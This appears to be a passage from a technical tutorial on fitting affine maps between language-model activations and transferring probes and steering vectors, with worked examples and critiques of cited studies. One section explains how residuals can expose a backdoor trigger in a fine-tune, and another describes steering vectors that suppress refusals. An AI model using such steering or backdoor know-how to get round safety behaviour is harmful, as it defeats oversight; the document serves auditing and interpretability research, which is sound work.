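Ordinary ridge regression shrinks M towards zero, but for a base model and its fine-tune the natural default is the identity. Predicting the change in activations instead, h_B − h_A ≈ Nh_A + b, and penalizing N fixes this. M is then I + N, and under a heavy penalty the map does little more than add b to h_A.

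### A worked example

Suppose the base model's activations on four tokens are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and fine-tuning applies M = diag(1, 2) and b = (0.5, 0). This doubles the second coordinate and adds 0.5 to the first, so the new activations are (1.5, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). Their average is (0.5, 0), and their squared distances from it sum to 10.

| Map | Squared error | Variance explained | Change explained |
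|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 | 70% | 0% |
| Shift | 2 | 80% | 33% |
| Rotation plus shift | 2 | 80% | 33% |
| Full affine | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The rotation doesn't reduce the error here because fine-tuning stretched one axis without rotating anything. If the map could also scale all lengths by the same factor, the best factor would be 1.5 and the error would fall to 1.

A shift reaches an R² of 80% without a matrix, and the identity reaches 70%, so a map's R² means little unless it is compared with those of simpler maps. The last column is more useful for studying fine-tuning. It divides the reduction in error by the identity's error of 3, which is the total squared change between the two models. By this measure, the shift accounts for only a third of the change.

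In the same example, ordinary ridge regression with α = 2 gives M = diag(0.5, 1) and explains 75% of the variance, less than the shift alone. Penalizing N instead, with the same α, gives M = diag(1, 1.5) and explains 95%.

### How many pairs a full matrix needs

If both models have d dimensions, M and b together contain d² + d unknown numbers. Each pair supplies d equations, so a unique solution requires at least d + 1 pairs. For Gemma 2 9B, where d = 3,584, the full map has 12.8 million unknowns and requires at least 3,585 pairs. A shift alone has only 3,584 unknowns. A rotation plus a shift has 6.4 million, half as many as the full map, but needs almost as many pairs to determine every direction. It has the advantage that it can't stretch the noise in any direction. When the models' widths differ, the number of pairs required depends on the width of the model that h_A comes from.

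The minimum of d + 1 pairs is far too small in practice, because least squares then fits the training data perfectly, noise included. If the activations are roughly Gaussian and the part of h_B that no affine map can predict behaves like random noise, twice as many pairs as dimensions gives a training error of about half the true noise and a held-out error of about double. With ten times as many pairs as dimensions, the two errors are about 0.9 and 1.1 times the noise. Tokens from one document resemble one another, so more pairs are needed than if they were independent.

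Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts, about three for each of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Half of these texts were the first halves of the others, so the sample is less varied than 12,800 unrelated texts would be. They used ridge regression and chose the penalty α on 3,200 further texts. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used much more data in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, with ten million tokens for their maps between pre-trained models.

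### A map fitted on 140 pairs

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fitted a map with far fewer pairs. They fine-tuned seven chat models to report when somebody had added a steering vector to their activations, and to name the concept it represented. To find out how one of them, Gemma 2 9B, did this, they added concept vectors at layer 28 and measured how much each one changed the residual stream at layer 41, the final layer. They then predicted this change, Δ, from the injected vector v:

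Δ ≈ Av + b

The map relates two layers of one model, not two models, but the fitting problem is the same. On 28 held-out concepts, the predicted and actual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85. Two simpler baselines did much worse, with 0.44 for multiplying v by a constant and 0.31 for predicting the same b for every concept. The second baseline is weaker than the shift described above, which adds b to the input.

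The 140 pairs give about half a million equations for 12.8 million unknowns, so infinitely many matrices fit them perfectly. A common choice is the smallest such matrix. It has rank at most 139, and its output depends only on the part of a new vector that lies along the directions in which the 140 training vectors differ, which span less than 4% of the space's dimensions. The map can still do well on new concepts if they vary along those same directions, or if all concepts cause similar changes.

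There is good evidence that the changes are similar across concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found a cosine similarity of about 0.75 between the final-layer changes for 18 held-out concepts and the average change over the training concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.31 for a constant b, because the constant that minimizes squared error is that same average. The two sets of held-out concepts differ, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. If 0.75 is the fairer baseline, most of the map's success comes from a shared direction, and the matrix adds fairly little.

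The offset b is also hard to interpret. The formula predicts a change of b when v is zero, but injecting a zero vector changes nothing. Either the true relation is nonlinear, or 140 pairs are too few to separate b from the component all concept vectors share. Either way, the map describes only vectors of the kind and strength used to fit it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe the transformation as a rotation, but their comparison shows only that directions change. Testing for a rotation would require fitting an orthogonal matrix as well.

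Their causal test is stronger evidence than the cosine. They added the predicted change directly at layer 41, skipping the layers in between. The model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 when the vector passed through all the layers. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, and random noise of the same length gave 0.309. Injecting the average change alone would be another useful control, since it might also trigger detection.

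Fonseca Rivera and Africa repeated the fit with the fine-tuning switched off. In this comparison, the base model's map reached a cosine of 0.79 and the fine-tuned model's map reached 0.83. But injecting the base map's prediction into the fine-tuned model did not trigger detection. Affine maps can therefore predict two models' activations about equally well even though the maps point in different directions.

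### Steering vectors and probes follow different rules

A fitted map can carry a direction from one model to another, but the right formula depends on how somebody will use the direction. A steering vector δ is a displacement, so it moves an activation from h_A to h_A + δ. Under the map, the corresponding move in B is

M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ

The offset appears in both terms and cancels, so a steering vector goes forward by M alone.

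A probe computes a score, w·h_A, and the transferred probe should give the same score when it reads B's activation. If M has an inverse, h_A = M⁻¹(h_B − b), and therefore

w·h_A = (M⁻ᵀw)·h_B − (M⁻ᵀw)·b

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new probe direction is M⁻ᵀw. The last term is a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of the scores but does matter if the probe has a fixed threshold.

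With M = diag(1, 2), the direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 2) as a steering vector and (1, 0.5) as a probe. Their cosine similarity is 0.8. The probe's second entry halves because M doubles the second coordinate of the activations. For example, the base activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1 on the original probe. With an offset of (0.5, 0), they become (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 2) after fine-tuning. The probe (1, 0.5) gives both a score of 1.5, and subtracting the constant 0.5 restores the original 1. Using (1, 2) as the probe would instead give scores of 1.5 and 4.5, even though the original probe scored the two inputs equally.

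In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) make the same point using a change of coordinates. The change preserves the dot product of a probe and a displacement, but it may alter the angle between two probes. In the example, the dot product is 2 both before the change, for (1, 1) with itself, and after it, for (1, 0.5) and (1, 2). The change preserves all angles between probes only if M is a rotation, possibly combined with uniform scaling. For a rotation, M⁻ᵀ equals M, so the two rules give the same vector.

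### Why the reverse map replaces the inverse

A fitted M rarely has a useful inverse. If the models have different widths, M has no inverse. If M shrinks vectors along some direction a hundredfold, its inverse enlarges errors along that direction a hundredfold. Researchers therefore fit a second map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, and transfer the probe as Nᵀw.

The map fitted from model B to model A differs from the inverse of the map fitted from A to B, even when that inverse exists. Suppose each model has a one-dimensional activation with variance 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The least-squares slope is then 0.8 in both directions, but the inverse of the A-to-B slope is 1.25. Both fitted slopes are below 1 because part of each activation can't be predicted from the other.

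The formula for the reverse map N shows that the transferred probe, Nᵀw, is exactly the result of training a linear regression with the same ridge penalty on B's activations to reproduce the original probe's scores on the fitting texts. The transfer needs no labelled examples of the concept, but the fitting texts have to vary in whatever the probe measures.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained the two maps together. Their loss is the sum of both maps' prediction errors and a penalty on the difference between an activation and its copy after a round trip through both maps, which makes the maps nearly undo each other. Chen and colleagues derived the two rules from sparse autoencoders, which use one set of directions to read features from an activation and another to rebuild the activation from them. The reverse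 map transfers the reading directions and the forward map transfers the rebuilding directions, while the offsets affect only the constants. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the distinction matters by transferring probes with the steering rule, and the probes lost nearly all their accuracy above chance in every transfer into Gemma.

### What happens when the offset stays in

Bello and colleagues transfer a steering vector v as Mv + b, which adds the same offset b to every transferred vector, whatever behaviour it represents. With b = (0.5, 0), the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1.5, 2) instead of (1, 2), and its opposite, (−1, −1), becomes (−0.5, −2), so the two results no longer point in opposite directions. A steering vector of zero, which should have no effect, becomes b.

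The shorter the vector is before the transfer, the more adding b changes its direction. The cosine similarity between (1.5, 2) and the correct (1, 2) is 0.98, but if the original vector is (0.1, 0.1), the result is (0.6, 0.2), and its similarity to the correct direction falls to 0.71. Rescaling the result to length 1 before steering doesn't help, because it leaves the direction unchanged. Bello and colleagues report that their transferred vectors steered the larger model as intended, so b may have been small compared with Mv in their experiments.

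The offset b would confuse the results more seriously if the two models were a base model and its fine-tune. If M is close to the identity, b is close to the average shift in activations, and after narrow training that vector can itself push the model towards the training subject. Somebody who transferred a "politeness" vector with the offset included might see the model move towards the training subject as well as change how polite it is.

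### What the residual can reveal

The residual is the part of the fine-tuned activation that the map fails to predict:

r = h_B − (Mh_A + b)

The residual contains changes that no affine map can capture, as well as any change that didn't occur in the texts used to fit the map. An auditor can therefore fit the map on ordinary text, run other text through both models, and look for unusually large residuals.

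The fitting texts determine what the residual can show. Suppose the base activation has a third coordinate t, which is 1 if a trigger word is present and 0 otherwise, and a backdoor adds 3t to the second coordinate of the fine-tuned activation. If the fitting texts include the trigger, least squares sets the entry of M that multiplies t in the second coordinate to 3, so the map predicts the backdoor perfectly and the residual is zero. If the trigger never occurs in the fitting texts, they contain no information about that entry, and ridge regression penalizing N sets it to zero. The residual's second coordinate is then 3 on a prompt with the trigger.

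The same thing can happen with any new behaviour whose condition the base model already represents linearly. For example, a base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without refusing either. If fine-tuning adds a refusal direction whenever a request is harmful, a map fitted on both kinds of request can predict that change from the base model's existing distinction. The fit is then excellent because M includes the new behaviour, so the strongest singular directions of M − I are worth examining as well as the residual.

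Ridge regression reduces the harm from a few examples of the behaviour in a large fitting set, compared with unpenalized least squares. If ten texts contain the trigger and α = 90, the fitted entry is about 3 × 10/(10 + 90) = 0.3, which leaves a residual of about 2.7. Unpenalized least squares would fit the full 3.

A constant change goes into b and not into the residual. This matters for narrow fine-tunes because they leave a trace even on unrelated text, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed. The residuals average exactly zero on the fitting set, so an average residual is informative only on other text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates an average shift into tokens by multiplying it by the base model's average Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and finding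 which tokens the result favours. An auditor could do the same with the average residual on a suspicious group of prompts.

Affine maps also predict badly on unfamiliar text, so a large residual doesn't prove that fine-tuning added anything. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on Wikipedia sentences and got an R² between 0.48 and 0.70 on held-out Wikipedia sentences, but between 0.13 and 0.47 on question-and-answer texts and restaurant-style reviews. Their three models were developed separately, so hidden fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop. A calibration set should therefore resemble the suspicious text in topic and format. It also helps to check whether the base activation is far from those in the fitting set, since errors in M have the greatest effect there. If a harmless fine-tune of the same base is available, its residuals on the same prompts give another comparison.

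### Outlier dimensions

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be much larger than the rest, and squared error gives them most of the weight. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, the large one accounts for 71% of the total variance. A map that predicts this coordinate perfectly and predicts only the mean of each of the others would have an overall R² of 0.71.

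The ridge penalty α also has to be set relative to the average variance of the source activations, because scale differs widely between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a typical length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A penalty strong enough to matter in Gemma would shrink any map from Llama almost to zero. R² doesn't depend on the overall scale, but it does depend on how the variance is distributed across directions. Sadeghi and Becker's maps into Gemma had the highest R² on ordinary text, about 0.70, perhaps partly because a few large directions were easy to predict.

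Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all coordinates equal weight in the score. This rescaling doesn't change the predictions of unpenalized least squares, but it changes those of ridge regression and Procrustes, and a rotation of the rescaled coordinates is no longer a rotation of the original ones. Reporting R² separately for groups of directions, ordered from highest to lowest variance, avoids these problems. Single tokens with very large activations also need care. Bello and colleagues write their objective with the length of the error instead of its square, which gives such tokens less influence.

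### Choosing the layers

For a base model and its fine-tune, the obvious choice is to fit the map between the same layer in both. The early layers may show little difference. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images, compared two versions of one model that had learned to output actions in different formats. Their average activations differed mainly in the final third of the layers, though comparing averages could have missed earlier changes that cancel across images. Where the activations are nearly identical, the identity map already predicts almost everything, and fitting a full matrix can add little except noise.

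Fitting a map between unrelated models requires a rule for matching their layers. Bello and colleagues chose layers at a similar relative depth, and Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance a depth of about 44% for all three models. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer with the highest average correlation with it, using a method that finds matching directions in two sets of activations. For Gemma 2, this paired layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model.

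Searching for the best match makes sense for transferring something, but when measuring how much two models differ, it makes them look more alike than they would at a layer chosen beforehand. Plotting the scores of all four maps at every layer avoids having to choose a layer and shows where a shift is no longer enough.

### Good predictions without the same function

Squared error weights each direction by its variance, but later layers may depend heavily on a direction with very little variance. If such a direction accounts for 1% of the total variance, a map can miss it completely and still have an R² of 0.99.

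*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a fine-tune whose effect lies mostly in a small part of the activation. The base model's accuracy on the task was 36.3%. Replacing its activations with the fine-tuned model's along just 16 difference directions recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Replacing another set of coordinates, chosen because the activations there follow a periodic pattern, raised accuracy only to 37.3%. A map that predicted everything except the 16 difference directions might score very well and still lose the skill learned in fine-tuning.

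Chen and colleagues tested function directly by model stitching, with the affine map as the translation layer. They measured the next-token loss, where lower is better:

| First model | Second model | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
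| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 combination did about as well as the smaller model alone, which is reasonable because the larger model received only what the smaller one had computed. The combination that started in Gemma 2B and finished in 9B was worse than either model alone. Yet when Chen and colleagues mapped the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back, the loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.53. The map had kept nearly all the information the 2B model needed, but in a form the 9B model used poorly. A successful round trip is therefore weak evidence that two models share a function, especially if the maps were trained to make round trips accurate.

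The same test works for a fine-tune. While the fine-tuned model runs, the researcher replaces its activation with the prediction Mh_A + b and checks whether the new behaviour survives. The identity and the plain shift are baselines here too. If the behaviour disappears even though the map has a high R², it depends on something in the residual. Adding the residual back one direction at a time can show which part.

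## Moving probes and steering vectors through the map

An affine map can predict activations accurately and still lose information the model uses. Researchers therefore also test maps by using them to move a probe or steering vector from one model (the source) to another (the target) and measuring whether it still works. They usually compare it with the native direction, which they obtain from the target itself by the same method.

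### Copying a direction into a fine-tuned model

A base model and its fine-tune normally share coordinates, so the simplest transfer is to copy the direction unchanged. This amounts to using the identity map. If the true relation between the activations is h_B = Mh_A + b, a probe w copied from the base model gives the score

w·h_B = (Mᵀw)·h_A + w·b

Under the map, applying the copied probe to the fine-tuned model is equivalent to applying a probe with direction Mᵀw to the base model and adding the constant w·b to every score. If M is close to the identity, the ranking of the texts barely changes, but the constant can still move scores to the wrong side of a fixed alarm threshold. Suppose a probe gives ordinary requests a score of 1 and harmful ones a score of 3, and the alarm threshold is 2. If fine-tuning makes w·b equal to 1.5, the scores become 2.5 and 4.5, and the alarm goes off for every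 request. The operator can fix this without labels by resetting the threshold using the fine-tuned model's scores on ordinary text.

A fitted map is useful here only if it does better than copying. Suppose the native probe has an AUROC of 0.95, the copied probe 0.93 and the probe moved through a fitted map 0.94. The mapped probe keeps 98% of the native probe's advantage over chance, but the copied probe already keeps 96%, so the map adds only about two percentage points.

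Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's structure in place. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on a number puzzle in which the model tries out sums until one reaches a target. Linear probes on the trained model distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones, usually with above 90% accuracy after the first few layers. Adding the probe directions to the activations could make the model declare that it had found a solution when it hadn't, or the reverse. They report that the base model has similar components for checking answers. This makes it plausible that a probe would still work after the training, but copying a probe between the models and measuring its accuracy would be stronger evidence.

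Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the vectors that models assign to tokens. For each model they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens, then correlated these similarities across models. The correlation between the base and instruction-tuned versions of each Llama 3 model was close to 1. This doesn't prove that the coordinates stayed the same, because a rotation of the whole space would leave the similarities unchanged. Small training steps give little reason to expect a rotation, though. The comparison also covers only the token vectors at the two ends of the network, while most probes and steering vectors work in the middle layers.

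Copying can also fail, as two earlier examples showed. A prediction fitted on the base model didn't trigger detection in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned model, and removing one fine-tune's misalignment direction from a sibling model made the sibling more misaligned. Both cases involve behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. A direction for something the base model already represented, such as sentiment, probably transfers better.

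### From small models to larger relatives

Bello and colleagues moved steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. To get a vector that suppresses refusals, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmful requests from the average on 128 ordinary instructions. They looked for a layer in each model where steering worked, fitted a map between those two layers, and tried the transferred vector at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers to harmful requests were harmless. They report that vectors transferred in either direction had the same effect as vectors computed in the target model itself.

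The test could have missed a moderate difference, because each point on the curves averages 15 samples. If half the answers are harmless, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. The judge also rated harmlessness rather than refusal, so an incoherent answer could count as a refusal.

Their second test used multiple-choice questions about tendencies such as secrecy, and scored each answer by the difference between the logits of the two choices. Scores under the transferred and native vectors were highly correlated on most tasks, with small squared errors. But both sets of scores come from the same 9B model answering the same questions, so they would be correlated even if the vectors did nothing. For example, if the unsteered scores on four questions are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the native vector adds 1 to each while the transferred vector has no effect, the correlation is still 1. Subtracting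 the unsteered scores first would isolate the effect of steering.

Lee and colleagues fitted their map without running any text through the models. They used least squares to fit a linear map from the source model's output vectors for 100,000 tokens to the target's. A model uses these vectors to score each possible next token. They then applied the map to steering vectors from the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, steering with vectors transferred from the 1B and 3B models usually followed the same trend as steering with the 8B model's own vectors across seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. In GPT-2, subtracting a transferred toxicity vector usually reduced toxicity on 1,199 difficult prompts about as much as subtracting the target model's own vector.

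The method's success is surprising because output vectors score activations the same way probes do, so a map fitted on them should follow the rule for probes, not the one for steering vectors. The two rules agree only when the map is a rotation, possibly with a change of scale. This suggests that models within these families are roughly related by such a map.

Sadeghi and Becker used both rules to move steering vectors between models from different families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). The probe rule, which is the wrong one for steering vectors, gave a weaker effect than the steering rule in all twelve combinations of models and concept. For vectors from Gemma, it gave between −13% and 7% of the native effect, compared with 62–81% under the steering rule.

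Results from other groups depend on the kind of map. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to transfer steering vectors. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group trained the autoencoder on the same data that had produced the vectors, and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. Because those data include the behaviour being transferred, a successful transfer is weaker evidence that the map would work for other concepts.

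Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of affine map in stitching experiments and used it to transfer sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between different sizes of one model family. Sadeghi and Becker point out that Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so those results can't show which transfers better.

### The best probe is often a poor steering vector

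Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it. Suppose the activations of true and false statements differ on average by (2, 1), and that within each group the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. The second coordinate has the smaller difference but is much less noisy. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (0.5, 4), so the best probe points along (1, 8). If the groups are Gaussian, this probe has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a probe along the mean difference. But the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.55, so a step along the best probe moves the activation only 55% as far in the direction of the mean difference as an equally long step along the mean difference itself.

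Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole series of directions between these extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within the two groups. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, while a very large λ gives the mean difference. They express λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until it changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. Otherwise, a direction could look better just because it changes the model more. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured how much it raised the odds of positive words over negative ones.

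In all three models and for both concepts, probes worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference barely worked as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering with it changed the model's answers.

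The exact best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56% on new data. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probe still differed from the best steering vector in every case.

### Probes and steering vectors between model families

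To transfer directions between models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text and used a different rule for each kind of direction. They scored a transferred probe by the fraction of the native probe's above-chance AUROC it retained, and a transferred mean difference by the fraction of the native steering effect it retained.

| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
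|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Transferred probes kept more of their original performance than transferred steering vectors did in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Part of the gap arises because AUROC is compressed near its maximum. If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred one 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 85% of the native probe's advantage over chance, but only 68% of the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. By the distance measure, transferred probes in the experiment kept 65–79%, and they kept more than steering vectors in nine comparisons.

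The twelve comparisons also share three models, so they are far from independent. Nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so poor fit may account for some of the lost steering effect. The results support a tendency for probes to transfer better than steering vectors, and the evidence is stronger for truthfulness, where all six pairs agree on both scales.

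A third concept was whether a model could answer a factual question. The labels came from each model's own answers, and the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Transferred probes still kept 89–96% of the native advantage. On questions that the model answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering towards "unknown" with a transferred vector produced 30–79% of the native increase in abstentions.

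A random vector gives a baseline for these percentages. With side effects held equal, it raised abstentions on such questions by 7 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the native vectors. A transferred vector that achieved only 30% of the native effect in Qwen would therefore give no evidence of a shared concept, because a random vector achieves about as much.

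### Agreement up to a rotation

For each word, Murphy and Brostow estimated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. To get it, they multiplied the word's output vector by the transpose of the average Jacobian, the matrix used earlier to translate activation shifts into tokens. They then fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words.

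Steering towards one word also affects others. A push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", for instance. Murphy and Brostow recorded these side effects on 2,499 other words, and correlated the pattern under the transferred vector with the pattern under the target's native one. Across 56 pairings of source and target from different model families, the average rank correlations were as follows:

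| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unrestricted linear map with ridge penalty | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between output vectors alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation recovered about 92% of what the unrestricted map achieved. The shuffled control, which pairs each word in one model with a random word in the other, shows that the result depends on matching meanings. The method in the third row uses the same kind of information as the token maps of Lee and colleagues. It did fairly well from the middle of the network onwards, but its correlation fell to between 0.44 and 0.48 in earlier layers.

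Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation for the rotation. Before each block, a normalization step divides the residual stream vector by its length. Stretching the stream along one axis would change the lengths of different activations by different factors, and the next weight matrix couldn't undo this. A rotation or a uniform change of scale doesn't cause this problem, so the angles inside a single model have a definite meaning. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles, and they leave that as a conjecture.

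They also moved word directions into models that process images. They showed Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures, two photographs of dogs side by side. They then took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it and added it to the left half. Across tests like this with various pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the steered half 92% of the time. The rate was 100% with the native vector, 0.05% without steering and 0% with a shuffled rotation. In the image generator SDXL, transferred vectors replaced the requested object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for native vectors.

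Both of those models learned from images paired with text, which could account for the match. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used image classifiers trained only on pictures and class numbers. Rotated word vectors from language models raised the score of the intended class in all 437 pairs of models, but the average rise was only 23% of the native effect. Transfer in the other direction reached 20%. About two thirds of the rise in the classifiers' scores also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was a general category rather than the specific object.

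In these tests the rotation achieved 84–85% of the unrestricted map's effect, so it was nearly as good as any linear map Murphy and Brostow tried on these directions. But the unrestricted map achieved only 23–27% of the native effect.

### What a successful transfer shows

If a transferred direction beats the controls, the two models have a usable correspondence for that concept on the kind of text tested, though their representations of it may still differ considerably. Sadeghi and Becker transferred mean differences for sentiment from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The transferred vectors had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no closer to it than directions computed from shuffled labels, but they produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Much of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a vector can steer well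 without resembling it.

Bello and colleagues interpret their transfers as evidence that models share a universal set of features. To support this, they used one linear map to try to predict the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B from the 16,384 feature directions of another for Gemma 2 9B. They describe the error, which had a Frobenius norm of about 114, as small. But if each feature direction has length 1, as is common, the squared error is 79% of the predicted directions' total squared norm of 16,384.

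A fit that poor could arise by chance. Each direction in the 9B autoencoder has 3,584 numbers, so least squares can explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of an unrelated set of directions, which gives an expected error of about 113. The two autoencoders also number their features independently, so there is no reason to expect feature 500 in one to match feature 500 in the other. Bello and colleagues found much larger errors for random matrices, but the error depends on the size of the entries, so the comparison is informative only if the random matrices had the same norm. Their case for universal features depends on this test, though their steering results don't.

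A transfer also can't give the target a concept it lacks. Suppose the source represents whether a text is sarcastic and nothing in the target's activations is related to sarcasm. Fitting the reverse map means predicting the source's sarcasm coordinate from the target's activations. The best prediction is a constant, so the transferred probe is zero and performs at chance. A transferred steering vector would fail too, because even if the map produced a direction for it, the target's later layers would have no sarcastic behaviour for it to bring out.

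Related properties make this harder to see. Suppose the target model represents exclamation marks but not sarcasm. If sarcastic texts in the fitting set often contain exclamation marks, the map will send the sarcasm probe to the direction for exclamation marks, and the probe will score above chance on similar texts. Testing it on sarcastic texts without exclamation marks, and on sincere texts with them, would show that it detects exclamation marks rather than sarcasm.

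A transferred probe can also fail for different reasons. The target may lack the concept, or the map may have been fitted on text that rarely expresses it. A native probe, trained directly on the target's activations, helps tell these cases apart. If it succeeds where the transferred probe fails, the target contains the information, and the likely problem is the map or the source's version of the concept.

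### Checklist for accepting a transferred direction

1. **Identity baseline.** If the target is a fine-tune of the source, copy the direction unchanged and check that the fitted map improves on it. For models without shared coordinates, fit a second map on shuffled pairs and also test a random direction.
2. **Held-out concepts.** Keep the concept's texts out of the data used to fit the map. Choose the layer and steering strength on one set of examples and report results on another, including examples that separate the concept from properties that usually accompany it.
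3. **Native comparison.** Report a probe's AUROC next to that of the native probe, and a steering vector's change from the unsteered model next to the native change. The native mean difference isn't always the best the target can do. For sentiment, one intermediate direction that Sadeghi and Becker transferred from Gemma to Qwen had 120% of its effect.
4. **Side effects.** Compare steering vectors at strengths that disturb ordinary text equally, then check fluency and unrelated answers on the prompts where the vector will be used, since equal disturbance on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disturbance there.
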